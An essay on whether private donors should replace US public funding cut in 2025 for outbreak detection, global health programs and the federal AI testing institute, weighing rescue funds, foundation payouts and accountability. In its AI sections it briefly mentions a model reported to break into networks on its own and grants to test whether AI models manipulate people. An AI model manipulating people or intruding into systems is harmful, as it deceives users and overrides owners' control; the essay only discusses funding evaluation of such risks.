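The danger these programs address continues. *Preparedness Can't Wait* (Basri, Nsanzimana and Basu, 2025) notes that Ebola, Marburg virus and H5N1 bird flu keep emerging while health budgets shrink. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Federal Public Health Funding May Soon Evaporate* (2025), the director of the New York City Preparedness & Recovery Institute also cited measles, which had spread from Texas to several other states. On AI, Sammy Martin, a researcher at the donor advisory charity Founders Pledge, writes in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos model can already break into computer networks on its own. He expects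 that within a few years, models could help someone build a catastrophic bioweapon.

Private donors can provide money long before the next presidential election in November 2028. The charities Founders Pledge and The Life You Can Save launched their Rapid Response Fund two weeks after the aid freeze, according to The Life You Can Save's *Over 100 Days of Rapid Response with Founders Pledge*.

How much protection the cuts removed is still in dispute. An outbreak in 2027 could easily have happened with USAID intact, so the question is whether the lost programs would have caught it sooner. Congress still appropriates most of the old health security money, and the State Department's new country agreements include outbreak work. If those agreements work well, the gap is smaller than the list of terminated awards suggests, but it could be very large if they are mostly not carried out.

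### How long a team lasts without money

Robert Rosenbaum lost his contract job at USAID in January 2025 and now co-leads Project Resource Optimization (PRO), which matches private donors with programs that lost US aid. As Rosenbaum explains in *How to Triage Billions in Aid Cuts*, USAID's strict accounting rules left the organizations it funded with almost no reserves. Many also did the work first and claimed the money afterwards, so they were already in the red when the freeze came.

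*When Foreign Aid Gets Zeroed Out Overnight* (2025), a podcast interview from Important, Not Important, argues that restarting a program costs much more than keeping it running, because the donor would have to pay the setup costs again and the organization would have to win back the local health officials it had walked out on, which would sometimes be impossible. A year of private money gives a program time to find another funder, hand over to the local government, or at least close in an orderly way.

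Rosenbaum also concedes that his team was wrong to assume that programs would all collapse within weeks or months. Some did, but organizations with other income lasted longer than expected, and late government payments for earlier work kept some programs running. Because the speed of collapse varies so much, a donor should ask how long an organization can keep going before treating its case as an emergency.

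This claim is also in some tension with the claim that trained staff are available. Caitlin Orth, Shari Turitz and Joel Sawady, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describe "a veritable army of skilled global health workers" available for hire after USAID cuts eliminated more than 20,000 jobs in the United States and nearly 240,000 worldwide. But if teams disperse in months, those workers won't stay available for long. The case for rescuing a USAID program was strongest in spring 2025. By late 2026 a donor would often be paying to rebuild a team, which loses most of the cost advantage Rosenbaum describes. The original argument still applies to programs that are only now under threat, such as CDC's work abroad.

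### Good programs without a payer

Donors usually have to choose from what governments have passed over, sometimes for good reasons. The 2025 cuts changed this, because the government dropped programs with little regard for how well they worked. A private funder could take over a proven program and pay only its running costs. Research studies offered even better value. Rosenbaum gives the example of a $1.5 million study that needs a final $200,000, without which the whole investment produces nothing.

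He recommends funding only some of what USAID used to fund. PRO started from every USAID commitment in fiscal year 2024 and kept about 600 projects, mostly by looking for the poorest countries and for types of work with strong evidence. It then asked the organizations what they delivered, to how many people and at what price, and cut some proposals to a size a private donor might accept. At the time of his interview, donors had funded 15 projects for $12 million, and another 45 had passed PRO's checks and needed $87 million.

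That is good evidence that cost-effective programs were available, but weaker evidence about biosecurity, because PRO built its criteria on a Johns Hopkins tool for estimating lives saved. PRO's typical projects treat malnourished children or provide routine vaccinations, where researchers can count the results. A laboratory that might detect the next pandemic is much harder to score that way, and may look like poor value in every year without a pandemic.

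Sentinel, an outbreak detection network that Pardis Sabeti of Harvard and the Nigerian-based geneticist Christian Happi launched in 2020, is the best biosecurity example. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Stopping the next pandemic* (2025), the network has trained about 3,000 health workers, run more than 300,000 diagnostic tests and sequenced about 17,800 viral samples. It lost millions of dollars from CDC, USAID and the National Institutes of Health, cut staff, and nearly shut down before the MacArthur Foundation stepped in.

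That is an impressive amount of activity, but its effect on deaths is harder to measure. Happi says that after his team brought a Lassa fever test to one Nigerian community in 2008, the fatality rate fell from 90% to 23.6%. Some of that fall could have come from counting more patients. If a hospital could previously recognize only the sickest, the test would add many milder cases and lower the fatality rate even if treatment didn't improve. Earlier diagnosis very likely saved lives, but probably fewer than those percentages suggest.

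### Endowments and payout rates

US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. Palfrey (2025) explains in *Six Hard Questions about 'Set it at Six'* that many stay close to 5% because a typical portfolio has historically earned enough to cover that payout plus inflation, which lets a foundation last forever. The MacArthur Foundation, which Palfrey runs, raised its payout to at least 6% for 2025 and 2026 and invited others to follow.

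Foundation assets reached an estimated $1.68 trillion in August 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Coffers Are Full as Pressure Mounts to Increase Giving* (2025). Donor-advised funds, in which donors set money aside for charity, take the tax deduction immediately and choose the recipients later, hold more than $250 billion on top of that. Amy Marks Dornbusch, who directs a family foundation, describes this money as "sitting untouched" in Katie Couric Media's *Trump and Musk Created a Crisis*. That's an exaggeration, since donors make grants from these accounts every year, but she is right that many have no particular plan for the balance.

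Palfrey estimates that foundations would give an extra $20 billion a year if they all went from paying out 5% of their assets to 6%. This looks too high, since 1% of their $1.68 trillion in assets is about $17 billion. He also puts current giving at over $100 billion a year, which implies that foundations already pay out around 6% on average, so fewer of them are at the legal minimum than he assumes. The gain would still be many billions of dollars a year.

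Palfrey argues that a foundation choosing between giving now and investing to give more later should compare what a dollar achieves now with what it would achieve in the future. If an endowment grows by 5% a year after inflation, a dollar kept for ten years becomes about $1.63, so a dollar spent today has to do at least 1.63 times as much good as a dollar spent in ten years. A grant that saves a functioning laboratory from closing might well pass that test. An ordinary grant in the same field might not, so a crisis doesn't justify higher spending on everything.

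Several foundations have shown that higher payouts are possible. MacArthur paid out 7.1% in 2025 and has extended its 6% minimum for two more years (Palfrey, 2026, *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028*). The much smaller Weissberg Foundation went from about 6% to 10.3%, according to *Philanthropy Opens the Vault* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025). But the same article reports that in one of Weissberg's projections, a severe market fall combined with steady grantmaking would shrink its endowment from $210 million to $40 million.

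The weak point is that the extra money may not go to biosecurity. Weissberg planned to spend much of its early increase on security for grantees who feared political attacks. The McGregor Fund, which also went to 10%, mostly helps people in Detroit with basic needs. These are reasonable choices, but they don't improve outbreak detection. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a rough estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum that predates the cuts, put all private giving for biosecurity at about $1 billion a year. Foundations can clearly afford more than that, but it is much less certain that they would choose to spend it on pandemics, and the $1.68 trillion figure is not evidence either way.

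### Letting programs fail for effect

Palfrey accepts that opponents of foreign aid will almost certainly cite private giving as a reason to leave aid to philanthropists, but he calls it "a terrible idea" to let that worry stop donors from helping. Benjamin Soskis, who studies philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that donors must do what they can to fill gaps where a lack of money would be catastrophic, but should make clear that this is not a long-term solution (*Foundations Remain Largely Mute as Nonprofits Face Slashed Federal Funding*, 2025).

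These statements rest on an old moral idea, most famously Immanuel Kant's, that nobody should treat another person merely as a means to an end. If a foundation could pay for the Ebola screeners at Entebbe airport but declined because it hoped a missed case would shame Congress into restoring the money, its plan would work only if somebody got sick. The foundation would find it hard to defend that plan to any of the passengers, who never agreed to take part and mostly can't vote in American elections.

 

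However, the objection covers fewer cases than it seems to. A foundation that declines to fund the screeners at Entebbe so it can fund a vaccine that would protect more people isn't using the passengers, because its plan doesn't depend on anyone at the airport falling ill. The same is true of a foundation that refuses because it thinks its grants would encourage further cuts, since it would be glad if someone else kept the screeners in place. Both foundations may still be making a mistake.

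The hardest case is a donor who declines to replace the money because they believe voters only notice a cut once they see its effects. This plan depends on visible harm, even if the donor regrets it and expects to protect more people in the end. A Kantian could not accept that trade, but someone who cares only about the total number of deaths could. Even that person would need a reliable forecast of how Congress will react, and the harm to the people who lose the program is usually much more certain than the political benefit.

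### What catastrophic risk adds

If a funding gap lasts four years, the world faces a small annual chance of disaster four times, and later spending can't reduce the risk in those years. The potential loss is so large that even a slight reduction in the odds can be worth a lot of money.

The Life You Can Save's *Rapid Response Fund* reports raising $13.1 million and estimates that it saved over 4,000 lives, or about $3,300 per life. To do equally well, a surveillance network costing $10 million a year would have to prevent about 3,000 deaths a year on average. It could do this by lowering the annual chance of a pandemic that would kill 20 million people by only about 0.015 percentage points, or 1 in 6,600.

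No one can measure a change that small, even though it sounds achievable. A skeptic who thinks the true figure is 1 in 100,000 would conclude that the network is about 15 times worse than emergency health aid, and no available data would prove either side wrong. Catastrophic risk therefore strengthens the case mainly for people who already trust the program.

The argument also applies to only a small part of what the government cut. Health security was about an eighth of the roughly $10 billion a year that Congress provided for global health, and much of the rest went to continuing problems such as HIV. Before the cuts, Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge argued in *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* that most government spending on health security didn't address the most extreme pandemics, and that private donors had to fill that gap. If he is right, a donor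 who worries mainly about engineered pandemics might do better to fund new programs that the government never supported than to replace the lost money.

The two goals do overlap. A laboratory that can identify Ebola quickly has staff and equipment that would also help with an engineered virus. How much they would help depends on the outbreak and the country. Wastewater monitoring, an example from the Effective Altruism Forum estimate, could work well against a slow, hidden epidemic in a country with good sewers but badly against an animal virus in a country without them.

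### Advocates on biosecurity and AI testing

Few well-known biosecurity specialists make the full case for philanthropy replacing the lost money. Sabeti comes close, but she runs a network that needed the money. The New York preparedness director urges funders to do "everything possible" to preserve local capacity, but he mainly proposes new public-private councils to coordinate emergency funds. The head of Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, warns that aid cuts leave the world more exposed to outbreaks and AI-enabled bioweapons. He or she asks for significantly more funding, but not specifically from philanthropists.

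Martin is the clearest advocate of private support for AI testing. He argues that the American and British institutes and the European Union's AI Office are small teams that need outside expertise even to carry out their basic duties. Founders Pledge made five grants worth over $1 million in the first half of 2026, including $500,000 for tests of whether AI models manipulate people. None replaced a cancelled US grant. One paid for polling and press work to protect the UK's AI safety institutions, on the grounds that defending them now costs far less than rebuilding them later. Rosenbaum's reasoning is the same, although Martin gives no figures for either cost.

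Other supporters of the federal AI institute mostly want the government to do the work. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* asks Congress to make the institute permanent and fund it properly. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* argues that the federal government should itself be able to test AI models for catastrophic misuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to fund and accredit evaluators, but it does so because companies run their own safety tests or choose who does, a problem that existed before 2025.

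The urgency argument applies to AI as much as to outbreaks, but the argument from abandoned programs mostly doesn't apply to AI, because the institute still has its appropriation and is still testing models. It also still gets outside help, including from the AI company Scale, which published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with it in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

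## The case for refusing to replace it

Most people who refuse to replace the lost money work for foundations or advise them, and they generally wanted the government to keep paying. Rob Nabors, the Gates Foundation's director for North America, told reporters in March 2025 that no foundation or group of foundations could match "the funding, workforce capacity, expertise, or leadership" that the United States had brought to fighting disease, hunger and poverty. *Bill Gates reportedly warned Trump his foundation won’t be able to fund* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes both him and a director of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, one of the world's richest charities, who said it had no plans to fill gaps either. *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the Gates Foundation's chief executive said in February 2026 that it would not change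 course and still hoped the US would return to funding global health.

Others go further than Nabors. The Hilton Foundation's *Philanthropy's role in a changing development landscape* (2026) summarizes an article in which the foundation's Peter Laugharn and two co-authors argue that philanthropy "cannot and should not" try to fill the gap. Devex's *Rockefeller Foundation's Rajiv Shah on the role of US foundations under Trump* reports that Shah, the foundation's president, said much the same during Trump's first term. "Cannot" and "should not" are different claims. If the only problem is money, a foundation that can afford a particular program has no excuse for refusing, but if foundations shouldn't fill the gap at all, the objection applies even to a $2 million program.

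The refusers tend to run four arguments together:

- The sums are too large.
- Each dollar comes out of work that only philanthropy will fund.
- Public duties need a payer who answers to the public.
- Some of the old programs were not worth restoring.

Many also fear that private grants would excuse further cuts. Foundations also had a less principled reason to keep quiet. Benjamin Soskis of the Urban Institute told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that funding causes the government opposes exposes foundations to political scrutiny. The administration had already signaled that it might investigate diversity programs at foundations with more than $500 million.

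### The arithmetic of scale

Kathleen Enright, who heads the Council on Foundations, calls replacement a "math problem". The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in February 2025 that, by the council's latest count, foundations gave $8 billion internationally, compared with $49 billion in US foreign assistance. To keep up their own work and replace all American aid, foundations would have to give about seven times as much abroad as they do now.

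However, Congress didn't cut all $49 billion. The foreign aid bill for fiscal year 2026 came to $50 billion, 16% less than in 2024 (Samantaroy, 2026, *US Congressional Leaders Agree to $9.4 Billion for Global Health*). That implies a fall of about $9.5 billion. Foundations could in principle cover this, since paying out another 1% of their assets would raise about $17 billion a year. But more than half of that would have to go to foreign aid, and less than a tenth of what foundations give now goes abroad.

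The loss is also larger than the fall in appropriations. First Focus on Children, an advocacy group, notes that in 2025 the administration rescinded $8 billion and then another $5 billion in foreign assistance, and spent the rest so slowly that some of it expired.

Mismatched totals also exaggerate the cut to global health. KFF's total for all agencies was $12.4 billion in each of the previous two years, and the latest edition of its *Breaking Down the U.S. Global Health Budget by Program Area* puts the 2026 total at $11.3 billion, a fall of $1.1 billion. Samantaroy's comparison implies a fall of $3 billion because its 2026 figure, $9.4 billion, covers only the State Department's main global health account. That account fell by $615 million, or 6%, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026). Of that, $400 million came out of the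 US contribution to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

Even $1.1 billion is far more than specialist biosecurity funders have. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest private funder of both biosecurity and AI safety. It gave $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026, according to its own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its giving to AI safety rose from $168 million to $351 million and is on track to pass $1 billion this year.

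| Public money missing | Amount per year | Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants in the nearest field | Share of the gap they would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health appropriations, all agencies, 2025 to 2026 | $1.1 billion | Over $150 million so far (biosecurity) | About one-seventh |
| Bilateral health security appropriations, 2024 to 2026 | About $150 million | Over $150 million so far (biosecurity) | All of it, with little left over |
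| The federal AI institute, from $15 million to the $84 million it is estimated to need | $69 million | On track for over $1 billion (AI safety) | All of it, about 14 times over |

These comparisons slightly overstate private funding, because some of the 2026 grants cover two or three years of work. The health security gap could also grow by $350 million a year if the US never restores its former contributions to CEPI and the Pandemic Fund, and no specialist funder could cover that amount.

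Philanthropy can sometimes replace the funding for a single program, however. In 2025, as in 2017, Bloomberg Philanthropies pledged to cover the US contribution to the UN climate convention, which was about $7.4 million in 2024. The outbreak detection network Sentinel lost millions of dollars, and the MacArthur Foundation kept it open.

In AI, donors can afford to replace the lost funding, so its size is not a plausible reason to refuse. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, five times the institute's funding gap. Its biggest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution, would run a fully equipped institute for almost two years. The difficulty is getting the money to the institute. The Institute for Progress expects that even if Congress passed the bill to create a foundation for private gifts to NIST, public money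 would still have to cover the institute's core work, while donors paid for things like fellowships and industry partnerships.

The scale argument also fails as a reason to do nothing. The Center for Global Development's *Foundations in a World of Falling Aid Flows* firmly agrees that foundations have too little money to replace government aid. It puts American foundations' giving for development at about $6 billion a year between 2016 and 2019, roughly the cost of one dam project in Mozambique, though it accepts that the figure is higher today. But it also argues that foundations should directly save some of the services at risk. It reports that Project Resource Optimization, which matches donors with cancelled aid programs, has raised more than $100 million for over 80 of them.

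When the Rockefeller Foundation's Rajiv Shah put out a statement on the 2025 cuts, a LinkedIn commenter asked what the foundation was doing with its $6.2 billion in assets, according to Devex's *US foreign aid has collapsed. How should philanthropy respond?*. At the usual 5% payout, those assets would provide about $310 million a year. That is very small compared with US foreign aid, but it would pay for 31 disease surveillance networks at $10 million each. A better argument for refusing to replace the funding is that Rockefeller has other commitments.

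### What a donor would have to give up

Jesse Lecy, who studies nonprofits at Arizona State University, told Rogelberg that foundations are "the venture capital arm of philanthropy." They pay for risky pilot projects, and funders with more money expand the ones that work. If foundations spend their budgets on the running costs of established programs, there may be nobody left to pay for the pilots.

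Whether a rescue is worthwhile depends on what the money would otherwise have done. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence, makes this comparison explicit by funding a program only if it expects the program to do at least eight times as much good per dollar as a fixed benchmark. A cancelled program that does five times as much good as the benchmark is still a good program, but if a donor saves it with $1 million taken from a program that does eight times as much, the money does three-eighths less good.

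Biosecurity has no common scale like this, so the trade has to be made grant by grant. Suppose Coefficient Giving wanted to keep a cancelled surveillance network open for a year at a cost of $10 million. Four of the grants listed on Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page, from before the name change, come to $9.2 million:

- $4.6 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which presses the government to prepare for biological threats
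- $3.43 million for SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for unfamiliar pathogens by sequencing genetic material from sources such as wastewater
- about $755,000 for a University of Pretoria study of far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that may be able to disinfect the air in occupied rooms
- $450,000 for Brown University's Pandemic Center

One year of the network would cost more than all four grants combined, and some of those grants may pay for several years of work. Larger cuts would be much harder to replace. The 22 mRNA vaccine projects that the health department cancelled, reduced or rejected were worth about $23 million each on average, more than a third of what Coefficient Giving spent on biosecurity in 2025. The old US contribution to CEPI was $100 million, more than that entire year's spending.

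The funder would also move away from its specialty. In its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving asks for work on preventing engineered biological threats and responding to them if prevention fails. Screening airline passengers for Ebola is useful, but it does little about a virus that somebody designed to spread before it causes symptoms. If governments neglect engineered threats, as Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge argued before the cuts, they are unlikely to replace the money that philanthropy moves out of this field.

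The trade is less painful than it was, though, because Coefficient Giving's biosecurity spending has grown at least fivefold since 2024. It could now save a laboratory network by giving up some new grants, presumably starting with the weakest, instead of closing the Observatory. It is fairer to compare the cancelled program with the worst grant the funder would still make, and the four above may be much better than that.

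Money may not be the main constraint. Coefficient Giving says it has too few staff to investigate grants, and that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. Assessing a cancelled program would take up grantmakers' time, which counts against rescuing it. But a program that has lost its government funding and is still running comes with trained people, which these fields lack. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, seems open to this. His *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists the retreat of government development aid among the reasons Coefficient Giving is seeing more good opportunities. The opportunity cost argument justifies a high bar for cancelled programs, but a program that clears it is as good a use of money as any other.

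### Who answers for the money

Foundations are no substitute for "predictable, publicly accountable" finance, according to the Center for Global Development's *What Does Philanthropy’s Global Footprint Tell Us About Its Role*. An official who runs a public program badly can face an audit, a hearing or a lawsuit, and voters can eventually replace the government. A foundation's board is much less accountable, and can stop funding work on Lassa fever, for example, if it loses interest.

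This matters more as public money shrinks, because the remaining donors gain influence. Semafor's *Gates Foundation CEO says philanthropists are ‘losing the argument’* reports criticism that growing reliance on the Gates Foundation is skewing the World Health Organization's agenda. Outsiders also have few ways to influence the big foundations. *Can philanthropy fill the aid gap?* (Alcega, 2026) points out that most of them, including Gates and Mastercard, don't accept unsolicited proposals. A laboratory that has lost its US grant may therefore have nowhere to apply.

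Private giving is also uneven. The Center for Global Development examined about $32 billion that 41 large foundations committed to particular countries between 2017 and 2023. Some countries received hundreds of times as much per person as others with similar incomes. Where several foundations worked in the same country, they tended to specialize in different sectors, which avoids duplication but can leave a whole sector dependent on one or two donors. Uneven funding is a particular problem for outbreak detection, because a virus that spreads undetected in a country without donors can easily reach one with many.

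The same data give a rough idea of how predictable foundations are. A foundation that was active in a country one year had a 65% chance of being active there the next. If those odds held every year, it would have only a 27% chance of staying for three more years. That figure is probably too low, because the data track new commitments, and a foundation that signs a three-year grant might not appear again until the grant ends.

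Still, it is hard to call the US government the reliable alternative. It terminated 5,341 aid awards in about two months in 2025, many of them partway through. The old system also wasn't accountable to the people it served. A patient in Uganda can't vote in American elections or for the board of the Gates Foundation. American aid was accountable to American taxpayers, which has some value, but that doesn't give her a reason to prefer no program to a private one.

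The objection is stronger for AI testing. Berger expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy, so some of the money for private testing could come from people who got rich from the companies being tested. Even an honest evaluator would have trouble convincing the public that the money hadn't influenced its findings. A government institute avoids that conflict of interest, although critics now worry that the White House could soften its findings.

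### Whether the old programs deserved to return

In *Why challenging global health funding cuts are an opportunity for reform*, Fabian Moser, a policy adviser at the British health foundation Wellcome, describes a system that needed fixing long before 2025. He explains that donors set up many parallel streams of money for single diseases, each with its own administrative costs, and that the money too often follows the donors' interests instead of the needs of the countries receiving it. Before the cuts, a group of governments and funders had drawn up a plan called the Lusaka Agenda to move towards health systems that countries pay for themselves.

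Moser also quotes Gerald Manthalu, a health leader from Malawi, who asks whether the system would "have reformed without such a shock". Manthalu thinks the incentives to change had been weak for decades because entrenched interests benefited from the old arrangements. If so, a donor who restores every program exactly as it was would also restore the obstacles to reform.

Other critics are harsher. *Foreign aid won't save us. Neither will philanthropy*, an opinion article in Devex, argues that the aid system was never broken, because its purpose was to serve donor governments and keep decisions in rich countries. *Why Philanthropy Should Help Build a Better State Department* (2025), an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, also criticizes private donors, calling their approach to foreign assistance "at best, incomplete" and saying they have yet to find cost-effective solutions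 that others can copy on a large scale.

These criticisms may all be right, but they don't show which programs to let go, and the 2025 cuts were indiscriminate. Moser isn't asking donors to stand back, and he acknowledges the harm. He cites a WHO survey of 108 low- and middle-income countries, which found that disruption to health services in some places was comparable to the worst periods of Covid-19. A health ministry struggling to keep clinics open is not in a good position to redesign its health system.

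A donor can also reform a program while funding it. A foundation could keep a laboratory's staff and equipment but drop the separate reporting system that its old American grant required, or it could put the national health ministry in charge. The reform argument is a good reason to change programs rather than restore them as they were, but it does little to justify letting a working laboratory close.

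### The view that someone else should pay

Supporters of the cuts reject the assumption, shared by most of those who refuse to replace the funding, that the US government ought to be paying. A White House spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, told Rogelberg that the president would cut programs that didn't fit the agenda voters had chosen and keep those that "put America First". Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, praised the 2026 aid bill as an "unprecedented reduction of spending" that would remove waste, according to Samantaroy. The president had wanted much deeper cuts, and his 2026 request would have given the main global health account $3.8 billion, $6.2 billion less than in 2025, according to KFF's *Administration Releases Additional Details of Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request*. For 2027 he again proposed deep cuts, with nothing for WHO, according to Ravelo's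 *Trump Budget Health Aid Cuts* (2026).

The most popular alternative payer is the recipient country. The administration expects most countries to become self-reliant under its global health strategy, and Congress partly agrees. KFF's *House Appropriations Committee Approves the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* describes a request for plans to move programs under PEPFAR, the US program against HIV, to "country-led efforts". The long-run case for this is strong, since a country that pays for its own laboratories doesn't lose them when US policy changes. But many countries don't have the money yet. Moser cites projections in which domestic health spending shrinks in 41 low- and middle-income countries and stagnates in another 69, compared with before the pandemic.

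Allied governments could also replace the lost funding. The president's 2026 request would have capped the US contribution to the Global Fund at 20% of all contributions, or $2.4 billion over three years, according to KFF. For the US to pay the full $2.4 billion, other donors would have had to contribute $9.6 billion. Congress instead backed a US pledge of $4.6 billion. It is reasonable to ask other rich countries to pay more, because they benefit from outbreak control too, but they have been cutting aid. According to the Center for Global Development, Germany, France and the European Union announced sizable aid cuts in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and worldwide official aid fell by about $15 billion that year after inflation.

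In the United States, the obvious alternative is state funding. If Congress had agreed to halve CDC's budget, the states would have had to replace much of the lost money or close programs.

A supporter of the cuts could argue that foreign aid should be left to private charity, so that Americans who value it can pay for it and nobody else has to. The Center for Global Development reports that about 62% of Americans think the country spends too much on foreign aid, although they also tend to overestimate the amount. Some people are clearly willing to pay voluntarily, since about 5% of US charitable giving goes to foreign affairs, a larger share than the government devotes to it.

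This works better for some causes than for others. A donor who pays for a child's malaria treatment can see what the money bought. Outbreak detection is a public good, meaning that it protects people whether or not they paid for it. Each donor can therefore wait for someone else to pay, and if enough do, outbreak detection gets too little money even though everybody wants it. Taxes are the usual way around this problem. Allies and recipient countries are also tempted to wait for each other, so leaving the funding to others may mean that nobody provides it.

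The federal AI institute doesn't need donors to replace its funding, since the president has asked Congress to increase its budget and the Commerce Department could find more money without Congress. NIST's laboratories share an account of about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress estimates that roughly 70% of it is flexible. Moving 9% of that flexible money to the institute would close its $69 million gap. A donor who covered the gap would be paying for work that the department has the money to fund but has not made a priority.

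## The case for temporary and selective support

Many funders agree that philanthropy can't replace government funding but still think some of the lost programs are worth saving. They would support a program only if it is cheap to keep, would be expensive to rebuild, and has a good chance of finding another funder before the grant ends. A laboratory might qualify if its staff took years to train and the national health ministry has agreed to take over their salaries next year. A program that only buys malaria drugs would not qualify, because it has no team to preserve and anyone with enough money can start buying the drugs again later. It may still deserve an ordinary grant.

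Most private rescue efforts in 2025 roughly followed this approach. Emergency funds raised more than $125 million within eight months, which exceeded what their organizers had imagined possible (Beaty, 2025, *Private donors raise more than $125M to fund aid programs*).

### How the rescue funds chose

The largest effort, Project Resource Optimization (PRO), recommended only about one in 400 of the projects it started with. According to the Center for Global Development's *Building the Future of Aid*, PRO began with 22,700 USAID projects worth $35.5 billion. It cut the list to about 2,000 by removing the sectors, countries and types of spending that seemed least likely to save lives or reduce extreme poverty cheaply. The team then looked more closely at around 600 of those and chose 55, which had a combined funding gap of $98.5 million.

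PRO kept costs down by asking for "radically simplified" versions of projects, often many times smaller than the original award. Helen Keller Intl, a nutrition charity, offered to keep a program in Nigeria going on $1.5 million a year instead of $7 million, according to Beaty. That could be an excellent use of the money, but the number of projects rescued overstates how much of the work survived.

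Donations to PRO came in quickly and then slowed. After about five months of work, its first $12 million had grown to nearly $46 million for more than 30 projects, according to the Center for Global Development. By late September 2025, the total was $110 million for about 80 projects. *Project Resource Optimization*, a page from PRO's current host, DIV Fund, puts the latest figures at more than $140 million and more than 90 projects. Katrina Sill of Founders Pledge told Devex (2025) that the initial surge of donations had waned, which she thought made sense because donors had only a narrow window before programs shut down.

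The Rapid Response Fund was much smaller. Its $13.1 million came from more than 1,300 donors and paid for 13 grants to 11 organizations. Its managers looked for severe shortfalls in the places the freeze had hit hardest, and then for evidence that a program worked and was good value. Founders Pledge and The Life You Can Save's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) projects that the grants will save 4,718 lives at about $2,800 each, down from an earlier figure of about $3,300.

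GiveWell gave more than that, making 25 grants worth about $53 million in direct response to the cuts, but this was only 13% of the $418 million it approved in 2025. Some of its donors wondered why the share wasn't larger. In GiveWell's review of the year (2025), its research director, Teryn Maddox, explained that the US had restored most funding for life-saving health programs. She also guessed that even if USAID had set its priorities perfectly, only 5% to 10% of its spending would have met GiveWell's standard. If she is right, a selective donor should expect to turn down most cancelled programs, including many good ones.

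These totals overlap because GiveWell gave $1.9 million to a program that PRO had recommended, and the Rapid Response Fund also paid for some of PRO's choices.

### The malaria guarantees

GiveWell's support for seasonal malaria campaigns is the best example of bridge funding that ended as planned. Health workers go door to door each month during the rainy season, roughly June to September, and give preventive drugs to young children. Planning has to start in the spring, but the aid freeze began in January, so an organization that waited to find out whether the US would pay could have missed the season.

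In an interview published by GiveWell (2025), Natalie Crispin, the program officer in charge, explains how the grants worked. The US had been paying for campaigns in 11 countries. GiveWell ruled out one early because it had less malaria, and looked into the other ten. In four, the US money came back soon enough. In the other six, GiveWell guaranteed the planning costs but released the money one month at a time, and before each payment it asked the organization whether its US funding had resumed. GiveWell committed about $8 million and spent about $4 million, a little of which it later got back.

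All the campaigns took place roughly on time, and total US funding for them ended up close to the 2024 level. One country received its US funding much later than the rest, so GiveWell made a further grant there to cover about half the cost of the campaign itself.

Crispin admits that nobody can know how much of this would have happened without GiveWell's grants. Since US funding returned in every country, some organizations might have survived without them. But at a cost of $4 million, the grants were worthwhile even if they saved only a few campaigns. They took more staff time than their size suggests, with about 60 calls over three months.

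This was also close to an ideal case. GiveWell had directed about $500 million to such campaigns since 2016, so it knew the program well and knew whom to call. It had no such experience with HIV, and Maddox says it couldn't make good decisions there at first. A biosecurity funder considering a surveillance network it has never supported would be in a similar position, and might need months of research, longer than the network can wait.

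### What happened when the grants ran out

Temporary funding only makes sense if another funder eventually takes over, and there is little evidence on whether this happens. PRO's published totals cover the money raised and the people reached, but not how many projects later found lasting funding. The grants in its first wave paid for another 12 months, according to the Center for Global Development's *PRO Initiative Reaches Funding Milestone for about 80 Projects and $110M raised* (2025), so most should have run out by about September 2026.

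Four donors pooled $2 million so that JSI, a public health organization, could hand over the planning of vaccine deliveries in Mozambique to the government and Gavi, the vaccine alliance, instead of stopping the work abruptly. PRO estimated that this would prevent 550 deaths among young children.

Other projects may still depend on private donors. The DIV Fund page lists "best bets", projects that have received some money through PRO's recommendations and could use more. It makes sense to keep funding programs that work well, but at some point this becomes ordinary charity, and donors should compare it with everything else they could fund.

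The Rapid Response Fund's managers chose to stop accepting donations after August 31, 2025, because they had concluded that the freeze was now the normal state of US aid and that an emergency fund was no longer the best response. Its final grant was meant to help governments take over the funding. It went to the Clinton Health Access Initiative, whose staff work inside health ministries, to help ten African governments move their remaining health money to the programs that save the most lives. Those governments had lost an average of 14% of their health budgets. Another emergency fund, from the advocacy group Unlock Aid, had already closed in April 2025. It had raised $2 million from small donors but couldn't win over any large ones, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

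### Cases closer to biosecurity

The largest rescue in biosecurity was of Moderna's vaccine against H5 bird flu. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 the US health department withdrew $766 million it had awarded to develop and buy the vaccine. CIDRAP's *HHS cancels funding for Moderna’s candidate H5 avian flu and pandemic vaccines* dates the original $176 million to July 2024, and the other $590 million was added in January 2025. People often put the cut at nearly $600 million, which leaves out the original award.

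In December 2025 the vaccine coalition CEPI agreed to pay up to $54.3 million toward a final-stage trial of an mRNA vaccine against pandemic bird flu. The trial, of about 4,000 adults, began in April 2026 (Moderna, 2026). About three-quarters of the volunteers are to come from the United Kingdom, where public bodies are supporting the trial, and the main phase should end in January 2027 (Ta Nea, *Παγκόσμια δοκιμή για το πρώτο mRNA εμβόλιο πανδημικής γρίπης των πτηνών*, 2026).

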